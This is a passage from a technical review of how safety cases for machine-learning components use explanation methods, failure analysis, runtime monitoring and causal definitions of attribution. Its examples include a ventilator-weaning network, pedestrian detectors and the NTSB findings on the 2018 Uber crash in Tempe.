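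Jia and colleagues could have run a better test, because they had already carried out an intervention by leaving out a group of patients and retraining. They could have counted how often each network wrongly predicted readiness across all the test patients. That would have directly measured an effect that influence functions only estimate. Influence analysis is best used to suggest where to look, and they also recommend it for that purpose when developers don't know in advance which data are causing problems.

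Because of the exclusion, none of the test patients had a failed extubation if they came from the final group of 2,299. The test scores then don't measure how the network performs on patients whose extubation fails, the patients the requirement is meant to protect.

### Agreement with clinicians

To show a valid clinical association, Jia and colleagues ranked the features by their influence on the network. They used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a reference input, and divides the difference among the features. Averaged over the whole dataset, the five most important features were:

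1. the patient's level of sedation
2. the share of oxygen in the air supplied
3. the ventilator mode
4. the peak pressure as the patient breathes in
5. the pressure that the ventilator keeps up at the end of each breath

Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist, which includes the oxygen share, the end-of-breath pressure and whether the patient is "cooperative and pain free". They also consulted clinicians and concluded that the ranking correlates well with clinical expectations.

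The comparison could have exposed a serious fault. If ethnicity had come first, for example, the developers would have had to find out why. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Jia and colleagues chose the 25 features from earlier studies and clinical judgement, so almost any ranking would have something clinically plausible near the top. They also don't say in advance which rankings would have counted as a failure. If age had come third, a clinician could easily have explained that older patients are frailer. A stricter test would have clinicians write down their ranking before seeing the network's, or would mix in rankings from deliberately faulty networks to see whether the clinicians notice.

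An importance ranking also doesn't show whether a feature pushes the prediction in the right direction. A doctor would expect asthma to matter in pneumonia, so a ranking with asthma near the top could have looked reassuring even though asthma lowered the model's predicted risk.

The ventilator mode raises a different problem because clinicians choose it. Jia and colleagues point out that some modes make it hard for a patient to breathe spontaneously. A change of mode can therefore mean that clinicians have already begun to wean the patient. A network could score well by recognising that weaning is under way, but that would be little help to a clinician deciding whether to start. Its feature ranking would still look right, because the features that record clinicians' decisions are the ones clinicians consider important.

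The scores also depend on the reference input. Jia and colleagues used the lowest value of every feature in the dataset, and in this setup a feature at its lowest value always scores zero. The thesis includes the scores for a patient who was taking no breaths of her own. Her spontaneous breathing rate scored zero, although a clinician would consider it relevant to whether she could manage without a ventilator. An assessor should at least ask what reference input was used.

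### Five changes for one patient

The evidence for robustness comes from counterfactual explanations. Jia and colleagues took a 78-year-old woman to whom the network had given a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A tool called DiCE then searched for similar inputs that would bring the score below 0.5. It couldn't alter fixed facts such as her age. The paper reports three results:

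- Five changes lowered the score to 0.44. They included a higher breathing rate and a lower oxygen pressure in the blood.
- Nine changes lowered it to 0.17. They included lighter sedation and a cut in the oxygen share from 100% to 40%.
- Five changes lowered it to 0.36. They included small differences in blood oxygen saturation and in the volume of each breath.

The thesis adds another, with seven changes and a score of 0.46. Since at least five features had to change, Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction is robust for this patient. Jia compares this to the safety engineering rule that a system should have no single point of failure. If changing one feature could reverse the prediction, one wrong reading could also reverse it.

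The smallest set the search returned has five changes, but a smaller set may exist. The thesis shows that one of the nine changes was unnecessary. When Jia restored the blood's oxygen pressure to its original value, the score moved only from 0.168 to 0.169. All three counterfactuals in the paper also share three changes: a lower end-of-breath pressure, a different ventilator mode and a successful breathing trial. Jia and colleagues don't report the score with only these three changes, although it would be quick to compute.

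Those three might not be independent either. In a breathing trial, the patient breathes with little or no support, so the mode and pressures can change with the trial result. In an analogy with single points of failure, the unit should be the event, because one event at the bedside can alter several features.

Jia and colleagues say that one patient is not enough, and they mark the claim as unfinished. If they had picked the patient at random, then by the formula for trials without a failure, one success would rule out only the possibility that more than 95% of patients lack this robustness. To bring that limit down to about 1%, they would need some 300 patients without a failure. Testing that many would take little effort, since a computer does the searching. The sample should include patients with scores near 0.5, because a prediction of 0.93 would have to drop much further to reach 0.5.

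If many features must change before the prediction does, the network may be robust to noise or insensitive to something urgent, and telling these apart takes medical knowledge. For example, if a patient who seems ready suddenly stops breathing well, a single measurement ought to be enough to change the prediction. Jia and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals could help clinicians plan treatment. This use requires a stronger assumption, that changing the feature would change the patient's condition as well as the score.

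### From what a model does to what it should do

All three methods describe how the network behaves. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object that describing behaviour does not justify it. Jia and colleagues agree, but reply that it is unrealistic to expect explanation methods alone to provide the justification, and that clinical judgement must provide it.

In a safety argument, every explanation needs a standard to judge it against. "The network relies mainly on sedation, oxygen and pressure" is a description. To establish a valid clinical association, an assessor also needs a standard such as "these are the right factors to rely on, to this degree and in this direction". The checklist and the clinicians supply part of that standard. They agree on which factors matter, but not on how to combine them.

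Jia and colleagues argue that machine learning is most valuable for complex tasks on which experts have no agreed rules, and that experts can agree on important factors more easily than on rules. This is a fair reason to show clinicians a ranking of factors, but their agreement with it is limited evidence that the network's recommendations are right, because two networks could rely on the same factors and still recommend opposite actions for the same patient. According to the thesis, clinicians have no consensus on a standard way to wean patients. They can confirm that the network is right when it merely repeats the checklist, but they could then have used the checklist itself. They have the least to compare it with when it goes beyond the checklist, which is where it might be better than current practice.

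The labels have a similar weakness. They appear to record what happened to each patient, so "ready" in effect means that clinicians took the tube out. According to the thesis, delays in assessing patients are a common cause of late weaning. The study excludes failed extubations, which removes some cases in which the tube came out too early, but it does not remove those in which the tube came out too late. The network could therefore learn the delays. A faithful explanation of such a network would show that it relies on sensible features, but not that its timing is late.

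Hazard analysis can supply a firmer standard. Another study in the thesis concerns a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Jia first worked out how the treatment could cause harm, and identified a sudden change of dose as a hazard. Jia then compared the largest dose change the model recommended for each patient with the largest change clinicians had made, and modified the model to reduce sharp changes. Measuring doses was enough to check the model against the standard set by this analysis. Jia's argument that the hazard is under control also includes a feature ranking, but only as one support alongside the dose comparison, the clinician's own checks and the infusion pump.

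For the ventilator, the missing standard is patient outcomes. A study would have to test whether patients who come off the ventilator when the network predicts readiness do better than those who receive usual care. Jia and colleagues state that their evidence doesn't justify using the network on patients and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They add that a valid clinical association does not imply trust, that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and that nobody has used the network in operation. The thesis further limits the approach to supervised models that use tabular data.

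Even with those limits, the study is more useful than a general statement that explanations help with safety. It ties each result to the named claim it is meant to support, so a reader can see which links are weak and what would strengthen them.

### What has changed since

Interpretability has since become less prominent in York's own methods. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues described an earlier version in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, which named performance, robustness and interpretability as the three model properties most relevant to safety. Developers had to specify how interpretable the model should be and then show that it met that requirement.

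AMLAS requires developers to set safety requirements only for performance and robustness. In the 2025 account, Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability and reusability among the practical qualities that influence a design, and ask developers to show that pursuing them does not compromise safety. Developers can still set an interpretability requirement if their system needs one, but a complete AMLAS argument no longer depends on it.

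Showing robustness now takes more than a count of changed features. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list the conditions that could affect it, including rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. The detector has to meet its performance target throughout the expected range of each condition. They propose increasing the density of fog until performance drops below the target, then checking that the road will not normally be that foggy. They also describe DeepCert, a tool that can prove, for each image in the verification set, that fog below a certain level will not change the classification. Such proofs need a lot of computing and don't yet work for many of the large networks used in industry.

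In this approach, the range of fog comes from the operating domain and the target comes from the hazard, so the result shows directly whether the detector is good enough. It doesn't show why the detector fails in thick fog, but an explanation method could help engineers find out. Even so, Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to set precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data requirements and how to monitor a component in service.

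Monitoring matters for explanations too, because they go out of date. Jia and colleagues say that developers should generate them again whenever they update the model. That is manageable for a hospital that controls its own network. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on language models that another company can change without notice, which makes the task harder. After such a change, an existing explanation would be evidence about a model no longer in use.

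Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in safety cases for AI. They include "causal/explanatory" as a type of argument and "mechanistic" as a family of evidence, alongside test results, expert opinion and data from service. A developer can therefore label an account of a model's inner workings as mechanistic evidence and state which claim it supports. However, Lee and colleagues also say that people cannot interpret the inner workings of a large neural network as causes or mechanisms, so developers of such models may not yet have reliable mechanistic evidence to include.

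## How are a component's failures traced to their causes?

Engineers trace a failure to its causes mainly to find where someone could have interrupted the events that led to it. This doesn't require a full account of how a neural network works internally, and engineers had methods for it long before they used machine-learning components.

### Fault, error, failure

Many of these methods use three terms from a model of dependability that Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues set out in 2004. A fault is a defect, such as a line of code that confuses miles with kilometres. It has no effect until the program runs that line and produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as a speed estimate that is too low. A failure occurs if the error spreads until the system no longer does its job, for example because a car brakes too late. Engineers can prevent the failure by removing the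 fault or stopping the error from spreading.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts this chain to learned components, whose code may be flawless. The adapted chain starts with a limitation in the training data or the design, such as training images that include almost nobody in a wheelchair. The trained detector is then poor at recognising wheelchair users, which is an insufficiency. This has no effect until a wheelchair user crosses in front of the car, which is the triggering condition. The detector then makes an error by reporting an empty road. Later parts of the system may still catch the error, perhaps because the radar reports an object in the same place. If they don't, and the error can lead to an unsafe action, Burton calls it a safety-related failure.

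Under this definition, the same detector can make errors equally often in two cars but cause far more failures in one of them. Burton urged the committees then drafting standards for AI in safety-critical systems to adopt this kind of causal model, and the causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800 resembles it.

### A contract for the component

To count failures, engineers have to define one. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, so Burton uses a safety contract, which limits how far the outputs may stray. If I is the set of possible inputs and M(i) is the system's output for input i, the contract is:

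for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

In the contract, A stands for the assumptions about the operating domain, such as daylight and a speed below 70 km/h. G stands for the guarantees that the output must meet whenever the input meets those assumptions. The contract doesn't cover other inputs, so a separate argument has to show that the assumptions hold in service.

"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a guarantee. Engineers have to decide who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden and how many misses in a row are tolerable. In Burton's example, the system has to detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. The choice of N matters because a detector that misses a person in 10% of images would miss the same person five times in a row in only one of 100,000 sequences,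 if the misses were independent. The true figure would be higher because successive images are not independent.

Since no one can prove the contract for every input, Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest acceptable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. Calculating the actual probability exactly would require a perfect operational profile, which nobody has for a public road. Engineers therefore measure a failure rate λ, the share of tested inputs that meet the assumptions but cause the system to break its guarantees, and check that 1 − λ is at least AC. This measurement gives every tested input equal weight, however likely it is to occur in service.

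### Four categories of evidence

Burton thinks that measuring λ will rarely be enough by itself, and sorts the evidence into four categories:

1. Direct measurement of the system's failure rate.
2. Tests of the model's insufficiencies. These cover how errors are distributed, which triggering conditions cause them, and how much an input can change before the output becomes wrong.
3. Measures during operation that catch errors, such as plausibility checks, a second sensor or a detector for unfamiliar inputs.
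4. Measures during design, such as collecting different training data, choosing another type of model or narrowing the operating domain.

The second category helps with the weakness of the first, because engineers who know which conditions cause errors can test those conditions heavily instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. The main measure in the third category is diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that a safeguard catches. Engineers turn to the fourth category when the other three together do not make a convincing argument, and then they measure everything again.

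Even if every test meets its target, concluding that λ is low enough is still an inductive step, which Burton calls a "leap of faith". To make that step smaller, engineers have to show that the properties they measured are connected to failures that matter. Making a network more robust to random noise, for instance, may not reduce the number of people hit. Burton blames the field's lack of consensus partly on this gap. Safety engineers have published argument structures but haven't said what evidence would be good enough. Machine-learning researchers have improved individual metrics without showing that the system becomes safer.

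### Two rows of a failure analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis is an established way to work forwards along the causal chain. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, then the causes, consequences and countermeasures of each failure. For a valve, the list might include "stuck open" and "stuck closed". A neural network has no such parts, so Burton's table for a pedestrian detector starts from classes of error.

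One row concerns false positives, where the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. The cause is a spurious correlation in the training data. For example, if most training images of bus shelters include someone waiting, the detector may learn to treat the shelter itself as a sign of a person. During design, engineers can change the training set and measure how well the network separates concepts. During operation, plausibility checks can reject a "pedestrian" who moves in an impossible way, and engineers measure the diagnostic coverage of those checks.

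Another row of the table covers incorrect classification caused by poor generalisation. Burton attributes this to an incomplete specification and to the difficulty of supervising training on a large scale. The remedy during design is a balanced training set, and the metric is how much of the operating domain that set covers. The table has "N/A" under measures during operation. If the detector mislabels a person, no later check in this analysis will correct the error, so all the protection has to come from design.

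The table contains no error rates, and Burton does not apply it to a real detector. The table also covers only errors that someone has thought of, so Burton recommends working backwards as well, from each failure found in testing to its cause.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, engineers test a system on 100,000 inputs that meet the contract's assumptions. In 400 of them, the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. A plausibility check rejects 380 of these, so its diagnostic coverage is 95%. The remaining 20 give a residual failure rate of 0.02%, which is within an assumed limit of 0.03%.

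In another 30 inputs, the detector classifies a real pedestrian as something else. No safeguard catches this error, so coverage is zero and all 30 become failures, a rate of 0.03%. That is three times the assumed limit of 0.01% for missing a person. The detector makes this error far less often than the earlier one, but it accounts for 30 of the 50 remaining failures. A better plausibility check would not prevent them. The engineers have to reduce the misclassifications by two-thirds, add an independent sensor or narrow the operating domain.

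Burton points out that a strong safeguard against one kind of error lets engineers reduce another. They could make the detector report pedestrians more readily, so that it misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. If false alarms doubled to 800, the check would have to catch at least 770 of them, or 96.25%, to stay within the limit of 0.03%.

Averages can also hide where failures occur. If all 20 surviving false alarms happened in heavy rain, and only 2,000 test inputs showed heavy rain, the failure rate in heavy rain would be 1%, fifty times the overall rate.

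Diagnostic coverage doesn't count the errors that a safeguard adds, so it can overstate the safeguard's benefit. SMIRK's anomaly detector had a coverage of about 97% for false detections, but it also made the system miss more pedestrians at close range.

### Where explanation methods enter

Burton puts explanation methods in the second category, under "introspective measures", and suggests using heat maps to analyse why a component fails on certain inputs. For example, if a detector reports a pedestrian at an empty bus stop and the heat map highlights the shelter, engineers can hypothesise that the shelter caused the error and test this by counting how often the detector fails on other empty shelters.

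Those counts, rather than the heat map, support the safety case. Burton gives explanation methods a supporting role because they do not necessarily measure a property that leads to errors. The acceptance criterion is a probability, and a heat map gives engineers no score to compare with it. The heat map also does not show whether the cause of a failure on one input accounts for one failure in service or thousands.

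Burton's analysis does, however, list a lack of explainability among the factors that make other measures less effective, because it limits both the checks on a model's output and the causal analysis itself. Most links in the chain rest on engineering judgement. Burton wants researchers to support them with statistical correlations, although a correlation without an intervention would not establish a cause.

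### Estimating confidence while the system runs

A failure rate from testing is an average over the operating domain, and may differ from the rate in particular conditions, such as fog at dusk. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a method for updating confidence as conditions change. Its example is a self-parking car that brakes when its object detector finds an obstacle too close.

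The method starts with a list of what the car must be able to do and the conditions each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on conditions such as the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun. The next step is to take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and draw a fault tree of the events that could cause it. Each event becomes a variable in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Experts fill in the tables at first and can later revise them with data from simulations.

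Other parts of the network represent the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the detector's uncertainty. The car estimates this uncertainty by running the detector several times on the same image, with random parts of the detector switched off each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary. When the sensors detect rain, the software enters "rain" as a known fact and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a new confidence score.

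Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator, by changing the weather while the software calculated the score. They don't report whether the detector made more mistakes when the score was low, which an engineer would want to know before using the score to control braking. Their measure of data completeness is also weak. It divides the number of times relevant scenarios appear by the total number of samples, so a dataset containing only one relevant scenario, repeated a thousand times, would be rated as complete.

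They also use decision trees to learn the limits of the operating domain from simulation records. Two of the published rules conflict. Under the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is low enough. A car travelling at 60 km/h in drizzle meets the conditions of both rules. Because the rules are readable, an engineer can spot the conflict and investigate it.

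The car also needs a safe response when conditions worsen. A proposal in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* concerns cars that drive themselves on some roads but may ask the driver to take over. The software would monitor how often other vehicles cut in, how fast they cut in and how soon a collision could follow. If these values left the ranges assumed in the safety case, the car would alert the driver and switch to a less automated mode. The driver then becomes an important safeguard, so the safety case has to estimate how reliable drivers are in that role.

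### SAFEXPLAIN

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, built several of these safeguards into software for cars, trains and spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated its six partners.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months of SAFEXPLAIN, describes three checks on whether a prediction deserves trust. The first detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog when the system was trained only on people. The second assesses whether the model is reliable even on familiar inputs. The third tests whether the input contains enough information, since overlapping objects may be impossible to tell apart. SAFEXPLAIN describes this work as explainability, but the checks mainly indicate whether to trust an output, not why the model produced it. In Burton's scheme, they are measures taken during operation.

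The partners also designed different architectures for learned components that only supply extra information, that intervene in managing safety, or that carry out the safety function themselves. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a July 2025 demonstration that used a design in which AI influences the decision but does not make it alone.

The car version runs in the CARLA simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) explains that one module detects lanes and objects, a separate module decides by fixed rules when to brake, and a third checks for anomalies and poor perception. For trains, the task was to detect obstacles on the rails. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) reports that the partner Ikerlan was preparing to run its scenarios in simulation, and suggests using explanations as evidence for certification authorities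 and for diagnosis during operation.

The spacecraft version uses camera images to estimate a satellite's position and orientation as the spacecraft approaches it. In a live demonstration, the team added sensor noise, delayed some images and disturbed the model. AIKO, the company that led this part of the project, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that the diagnostics detected every anomaly.

The demonstration supports a much weaker claim than AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is a "deployable reality". The team chose the anomalies itself, and AIKO doesn't state how many there were or how often the diagnostics raised a false alarm. Even 30 detections out of 30 random anomalies would be consistent with a miss rate of about 10%. The project's more lasting contributions may be its open-source software and exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025). The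 catalogue defines scenarios for all three industries, which other engineers can use as a starting point for their own failure analysis.

The French company CLEARSY describes a different approach, for trains, in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026). A neural network proposes where the track runs, and an independent controller checks the proposal against what engineers know about railways, such as the 1,435 mm between rails and the limit on how sharply they can bend. The system has to guarantee that the distance it reports as clear is always shorter than the actual clear distance, so that the train can stop in time. According to a presentation by CLEARSY (2026), the network trained on only 650 images from a train game and was about 90% accurate. That is acceptable because the safety argument relies entirely on the controller, so nobody has to justify how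 the network works. Pedestrians have no standard width or fixed route, so an equivalent controller for SMIRK would be much harder to write.

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of what the software made of her:

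| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
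| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors worked, and first detected her about 107 metres away. The software misclassified her throughout, but that did not have to be fatal. The greater problem was that the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object whenever its label for her changed. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, even without a correct label. In Burton's terms, a later part of the system made the error worse when it could have compensated for it.

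At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 metres away. A rough calculation from its recorded speed suggests that it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. But the software first predicted that the "bicycle" would stay where it was, and then that it would continue along the next lane, so it did not brake.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. When the second was up, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

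The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one conflicting command over another. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

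That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it traces that failure to Uber. People are very poor at watching for rare faults in automation, and they get worse as the automation improves. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety division. The NTSB also cites Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

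The triggering condition was also foreseeable. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this. Yet the software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Analysing what would happen if the software also misclassified such a pedestrian could have exposed the danger before the crash.

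Investigators could reconstruct all this because the system had recorded its classifications and predictions. The records don't show why the classifier kept changing its classification. The NTSB attributes the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk in one place, but elsewhere states that the software could identify pedestrians and did not allow for them crossing there. An explanation method might have helped to settle this, but Uber was able to make its main repairs without one. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second wait and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time.

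## When did an input feature cause an output?

The records from Tempe don't show which parts of the sensor data were responsible for the software's changing classifications. Engineers use feature attributions and counterfactual explanations to answer this kind of question. Whether these methods succeed depends on what "responsible" means, and researchers use several definitions that can give different answers for the same network and input.

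### Causal models and interventions

Most of these definitions rely on a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match can start. The variables L, M and F stand for lightning, match and fire, and each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equation for F sets it to 1 whenever L or M is 1. Modellers take background conditions, such as dry wood, as given.

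The equations run only from cause to effect. To intervene on a variable, a modeller replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting M to 0 shows whether the forest would have burned without the match. Setting F to 0 has no effect on M, because putting out a fire doesn't undo lighting the match. By contrast, someone who observes that a dry forest hasn't burned can infer that nobody dropped a lit match there.

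A learned component fits this scheme unusually well because engineers already have the equation for its output, which is the network itself. They can set any input, or any unit inside the network, to any value and run the network again. But they rarely have reliable equations for the world that produced the inputs.

The choice of variables limits what can count as a cause. If a modeller leaves oxygen in the background, oxygen can't be a cause of the fire in that model. If a model of the Tempe crash contained only the classifier and its inputs, Uber's one-second delay couldn't be a cause either. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model represents the situation better.

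### The record and the patient

The causes of a model's output are a separate question from the causes of the outcome in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature of a real object from the number the algorithm receives as input. The two are normally equal, but an engineer can change the number without changing the object. The effect of that change on the output depends only on the algorithm, so the engineer doesn't need to know how the real features influence one another.

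The counterfactuals for the 78-year-old woman on a ventilator are changes of this kind. Entering one of them in her record would flip the prediction without changing how ill she is.

The changes listed in a counterfactual differ in what a clinician can do about them at the bedside. A clinician can turn down the ventilator's end-of-breath pressure, but the patient may not tolerate it, and her heart rate and blood oxygen could then change as well. The counterfactual holds both fixed unless it lists them. A clinician can run a breathing trial but can't set its result to "successfully completed", and the result is mainly evidence of how well the patient can already breathe. Other changes, such as a lower oxygen pressure in her blood, don't look like treatments.

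Jia and colleagues expect clinicians to also rely on their own knowledge when they use counterfactuals to plan treatment. To justify using counterfactuals this way, researchers would need equations for the patient as well as the network, and the equations for the patient have to come from medical knowledge or trials. The record is enough for claims about faulty readings, because engineers can change a reading and run the network again.

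### Two features that always agree

Feature attribution raises a similar problem even when the question is only about the model. SHAP and related methods use Shapley values to score input features. They start from the model's average output and reveal the features one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output.

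A network needs a value for every input, so the method has to fill in values for the features it hasn't revealed yet. It can draw them from cases that match the revealed values (conditioning) or from all cases, regardless of the revealed values (intervening).

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, the two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1.

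| Features revealed | Expected output when conditioning | Expected output when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when x2 alone is revealed. In the data, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so conditioning on x2 = 1 gives an expected output of 1. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore gets credit for the whole rise of 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4. Intervening to set x2 = 1 leaves x1 equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output doesn't change until x1 is revealed. As a result, x1 gets 1/2 in either order and x2 gets 0.

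Janzing and colleagues argue for intervening on features rather than conditioning on them, because a feature that the model ignores should not get credit for its output. SHAP's inventors defined their scores by conditioning, but approximated them by intervening because that was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to bring the approximation closer to the original definition, which Janzing and colleagues think made the scores worse.

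The difference could matter for safety. Suppose x1 and x2 come from two sensors that measure the same thing. If the x1 sensor got stuck at 0, the output would be wrong half the time, while a fault in the x2 sensor would change nothing. An engineer who saw scores of 1/4 each might wrongly conclude that the component relies on both sensors equally and could cope with losing either.

The main objection to intervening is that it tests the model on inputs that don't occur. In this example, it uses x1 = 0 with x2 = 1, a combination with zero probability. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as an out-of-distribution problem. A simple formula gives the correct output for this combination, but a network trained without examples of it might output anything.

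For example, suppose one network outputs x1, another outputs x2, and a third outputs 1 only if both features are 1. They agree on every case in the data, so no test on those data can distinguish them. Conditioning gives each feature a score of 1/4 in all three networks. Intervening gives x1 and x2 scores of 1/2 and 0 in the first network, 0 and 1/2 in the second, and 1/4 each in the third. These differences come only from combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. They are very useful if a sensor might fail, but irrelevant if the features will always agree in service.

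Conditioning takes extra work, because someone has to model how the features depend on one another. It also assigns importance to features that influence the output only indirectly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* notes that researchers disagree about whether this is a benefit or a paradox.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a compromise that sets features by intervention but also counts their effects through other features. This requires causal knowledge of the world. If x2 produces x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal to 1, and each feature gets a score of 1/4. If x1 produces x2, or something else produces both, x2 gets 0. The same model and data can therefore yield different scores, depending on what the engineer believes about what causes what.

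Scores computed by intervening on features still compare an output with the average output. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. Suppose both are now 2, but x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 in only 10%. Then x1 scores 0.1 and x2 scores 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues consider this reasonable because the rarer value contributes more to making this output unusual. But it means that zebra crossings could get a low score even if a detector relied heavily on them, if nearly every image contained one.

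*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends intervening for debugging and causal reasoning, and conditioning to measure how well a feature predicts the output in the observed data. It also recommends that researchers state which version they computed. A safety case should include this too, as context for any claim that relies on the scores. Intervening is the right choice for a claim about sensor faults.

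### Two cues, either of which is enough

Suppose a pedestrian detector fires if an image contains a head or a pair of legs, and the image contains both. Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, a cue caused the output if the output would have been different without it. If an engineer hides either cue, the detector still fires because of the other, so by this test neither cue caused the output.

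Halpern and Pearl discuss the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a match, when either match would burn down the forest. They propose a definition of an actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event. In a given model and background, the fact that X has the value x is an actual cause of an output if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1:** X does have the value x, and the output does occur.
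- **AC2:** The model's variables can be split into a group Z, which contains X and carries its influence, and a group W with the rest. Some other value of X and some setting of W must then pass two checks:
  - **(a)** Changing both X and W to these values prevents the output.
  - **(b)** If X keeps its actual value, the output still occurs when any of the variables in W take their new values, even if any of those in Z are held at their actual values.
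- **AC3:** X contains nothing superfluous. This matters when X stands for several facts together, such as lighting a match and sneezing.

Check (a) is a but-for test that allows other things to change too. Check (b) ensures that those other changes alone don't prevent the output.

To apply the definition to the head, we put the legs in W and hide them. Hiding the head as well stops the detector from firing, but while the head is visible, the detector fires whether or not the legs are hidden. The head is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so are the legs. Halpern and Pearl call this version of the definition preliminary, but they later change it only slightly.

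If the detector needed both cues to fire, the definition would again count each of them as a cause. A list of causes therefore doesn't show whether the detector needs both cues or whether either is enough, which an engineer needs to know when pedestrians are partly hidden. The but-for test does show this, because hiding one cue stops the detector only if it needs both.

Halpern later modified the definition so that modellers may hold the variables in W only at their actual values. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses this version. Because the legs are visible in the image, modellers can no longer hide them when testing the head. The cause is now the head and legs together, and each is only part of it.

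The modified definition still handles backups correctly. Suppose a car has a second detector that runs only when the main one doesn't fire. The main detector fires and the car brakes. Without the main detector, the backup would have fired and the car would still have braked, so by the but-for test the main detector didn't cause the braking. The modified definition lets a modeller hold the backup in its actual state, which was not firing. If the modeller then switches off the main detector, the car doesn't brake, so the main detector was the cause. Chockler and Halpern describe an example with the same structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first.

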